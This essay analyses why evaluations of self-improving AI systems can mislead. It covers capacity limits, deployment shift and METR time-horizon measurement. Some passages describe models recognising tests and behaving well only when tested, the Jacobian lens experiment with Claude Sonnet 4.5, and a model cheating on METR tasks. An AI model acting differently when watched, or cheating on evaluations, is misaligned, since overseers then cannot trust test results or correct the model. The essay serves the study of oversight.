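A self-improving system can also lose the ability to learn reliably from its data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a system that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups, depending on whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each number. The system may raise the polynomial's degree, which lets the curve bend more often, whenever this improves its own measure of success.

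A polynomial of degree 499 can reproduce any grouping of 500 different numbers, even a random one. It will get a perfect score on 500 training examples whether or not there is a pattern to learn, so the score doesn't predict how it will do on the next example, even though each increase in degree looked like progress.

Learning theory measures this flexibility, or capacity, by the VC dimension. It is the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way, and for polynomials of degree d it is d + 1. The difference between a model's training score and its true score can be roughly as large as

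√(capacity / number of examples)

With 10,000 examples and a capacity of 100, that is about 10 percentage points. With a capacity of 10,000, there is no useful limit.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent can still learn from a finite number of examples, whatever distribution they come from, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models it could reach under its own rules. Ordinary learning theory then applies to that whole collection of models. Without such a limit, any number of examples may be too few, because the agent might reach models flexible enough to fit them in any pattern.

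The limit on flexibility must cover all the reachable models together. An agent that can move among infinitely many families of models may be able to fit any data, even if each family contains only one model and so has no flexibility of its own.

The proposed safeguard accepts a change only if it improves the validation score by a set margin and keeps the new family of models below a capacity limit that depends on the number of training examples. A change that only speeds up the search over the same polynomials easily meets the second condition, but one that raises their degree may not.

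The theorem concerns a worst-case guarantee, so a system that exceeds the limit may still learn. Large neural networks, for example, can often memorise their training data and still do well on new data. The theorem also doesn't affect a fresh held-out test, which gives an unbiased score for any single fixed model, however flexible. Unlimited capacity is most dangerous when a loop has run out of fresh tests and evaluates its models on old data. The proof also assumes that examples are independent and come from a distribution that never changes, which is unlikely to stay true for long once a system is in use.

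### When deployment differs from the test

A successor can beat its parent on every fair test and still perform worse in use. For example, the parent might solve 80% of both ordinary and unusual tasks, while the successor solves 90% of the ordinary ones and 50% of the unusual ones.

| Share of unusual tasks | Parent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the test | 80% | 86% |
| 40%, as in deployment | 80% | 74% |

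More test items of the same kind would make developers more confident in the wrong choice. Developers could see the problem by scoring the two kinds of task separately, but only if they knew which distinction mattered. Self-improvement makes such shifts more likely, because people tend to give a better agent harder work and wider permissions.

Tests can also miss rare failures. If a version passes 300 independent safety tests without a failure, developers can only be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, it would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure.

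### When the model recognises the test

The shift is worse if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of certain real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them. It then misbehaves in 0.5% of tests. If its successor recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.05%, so the successor looks ten times safer even though its real behaviour hasn't changed.

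Selecting versions for clean test results favours those that recognise tests, whether or not anyone intends this. Adding more test items doesn't help, because the model can recognise those too.

In the Jacobian lens experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. This is some evidence that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that the situation wasn't real. The experiment doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because changing its activations may also have affected it in other ways.

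Developers can build tests from real past tasks, and they can also compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in deployment. The comparison is more informative because it can reveal differences that no test would show, but developers find them only after release.

A successor could pass every capability test and still behave differently from its parent when nobody is checking. For example, METR (2026) tried to find out how much Claude Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research at Anthropic in its pre-release evaluation of the model. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, and it says the published summary doesn't attempt to assess the model's alignment.

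### When the test runs out of hard tasks

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's method needs tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had little basis for an upper limit on its estimate. The estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

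A simple model shows why the estimate becomes so unstable. Suppose the odds of success halve each time a task becomes twice as long. If the longest tasks in the test take 16 hours, the time horizon is 16 hours times the odds of success on them:

- A model that solves 50% of these tasks has odds of 1 and a horizon of 16 hours.
- At 80%, the odds are 4 and the horizon is 64 hours.
- At 90%, the odds are 9 and the horizon is 144 hours.

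With only ten such tasks, a single extra success can raise the estimate from 64 to 144 hours.

Cheating also makes test results unreliable for predicting how the next version behaves. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted the attempts in which the model cheated as failures, over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours under another scoring method. This 24-fold range is too wide to show whether a successor is better than its parent.

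Harder tasks would help, but they may be difficult to make. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher points to agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. The essay suggests that METR may struggle to create software tasks long enough to measure what agents can do. Such tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because someone has to estimate how long a person would take.

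### Judgement and everyday research

Measuring longer software tasks still leaves out work that no program can score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's time horizon for this and quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since a model that completes long software tasks can clearly do something useful, but the list is a good reason not to apply the time horizon to other kinds of work.

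METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks that a program can check, but they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff thought that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the update.

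The same article says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were clearly below it. Both statements could be true if the bar is lower than real usefulness, for example if a design only has to be worth developing further. The article doesn't define the bar, so it supports a claim of progress but doesn't show that models can now design evaluations METR would use. This skill is important for a self-improving system because without it the system will depend on other people's tests, which are becoming too easy for it.

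Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Research at AI companies includes a lot of such work, and published estimates of the task length agents can handle there are much shorter than those based on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses company data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

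Part of this difference arises because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. If that explained a full factor of ten, the remaining differences would be about four-fold and three-fold. Naam is still right that a benchmark estimate in hours is a poor guide to how reliably an agent will do a researcher's next task.

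The 80% threshold also makes the agents look weaker than a 50% threshold would. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these success rates on its own research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded on nearly half of the tasks of two to four hours, though they were 80% reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. An agent that succeeds half the time can save a lot of work if someone checks the results, but a loop that runs without people needs much higher reliability.

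Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The overall success rate could therefore rise because researchers gave the agents more monitoring to do, even if the agents hadn't improved at anything.

These measurements come from the company that makes the agents. Anthropic gave METR, an outside group, a rare look at similar evidence, but METR had to leave most of it out of the published assessment.

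### Small risks over many generations

Even a reliable gate may not be reliable enough for a long chain of successors. Suppose each generation keeps a desirable property, such as honesty about test results, with a probability of 0.99. If the generations are independent, the chance that the property survives all 50 is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60%

If each generation has a 99% chance of keeping a property the previous one had, the chance that the property lasts 100 generations is 37%. For a 95% chance of it lasting 50 generations, each generation would have to keep it with a probability of about 99.9%.

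The result changes considerably without the convenient assumption of independence. Each row of the table starts with an average risk of 1% in the first generation, before any outside check.

| What happens | Chance that generation 50 has the property |
|---|---|
| Every generation has an independent 1% risk | 60% |
| Half of all projects have no risk, the other half have 2% per generation | 68% |
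| The risk grows by 5% of its value each generation | 12% |
| An outside check blocks 9 out of 10 losses before release | 95% |
| People restore a lost property with a 20% chance per generation | 95% |

In the second row, some projects are safer than others. Failures are concentrated in the riskier ones, so more chains survive than would if failures were independent. If 1% of projects had a flaw that appeared immediately and the rest had none, 99% would still have the property after 50 generations.

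Correlation between projects is a concern. Among 100 independent chains, about 40 would lose the property within 50 generations, and developers could learn from the first few failures. If all 100 used the same base model and the same gate, they might all lose it at once, leaving developers no unaffected system for comparison.

The third row is a particular concern for self-improvement because a version that has become slightly worse at judging changes also helps to choose its successor. The risk may therefore rise from one generation to the next. A fixed outside check prevents this part of the decline because its standards don't depend on the system.

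Blocking a loss is better than repairing it later, even though both give the same figure in the table. With repair, only 60% of chains keep the property the whole time, and a chain that loses it goes without it for five generations on average. During those generations the system may do serious damage, including to the tests or records that people need for the repair. Repair also works only for losses that someone notices. If 1 loss in 10 is invisible to every check, those losses accumulate, and restoring the parent doesn't help when the parent has the same fault.
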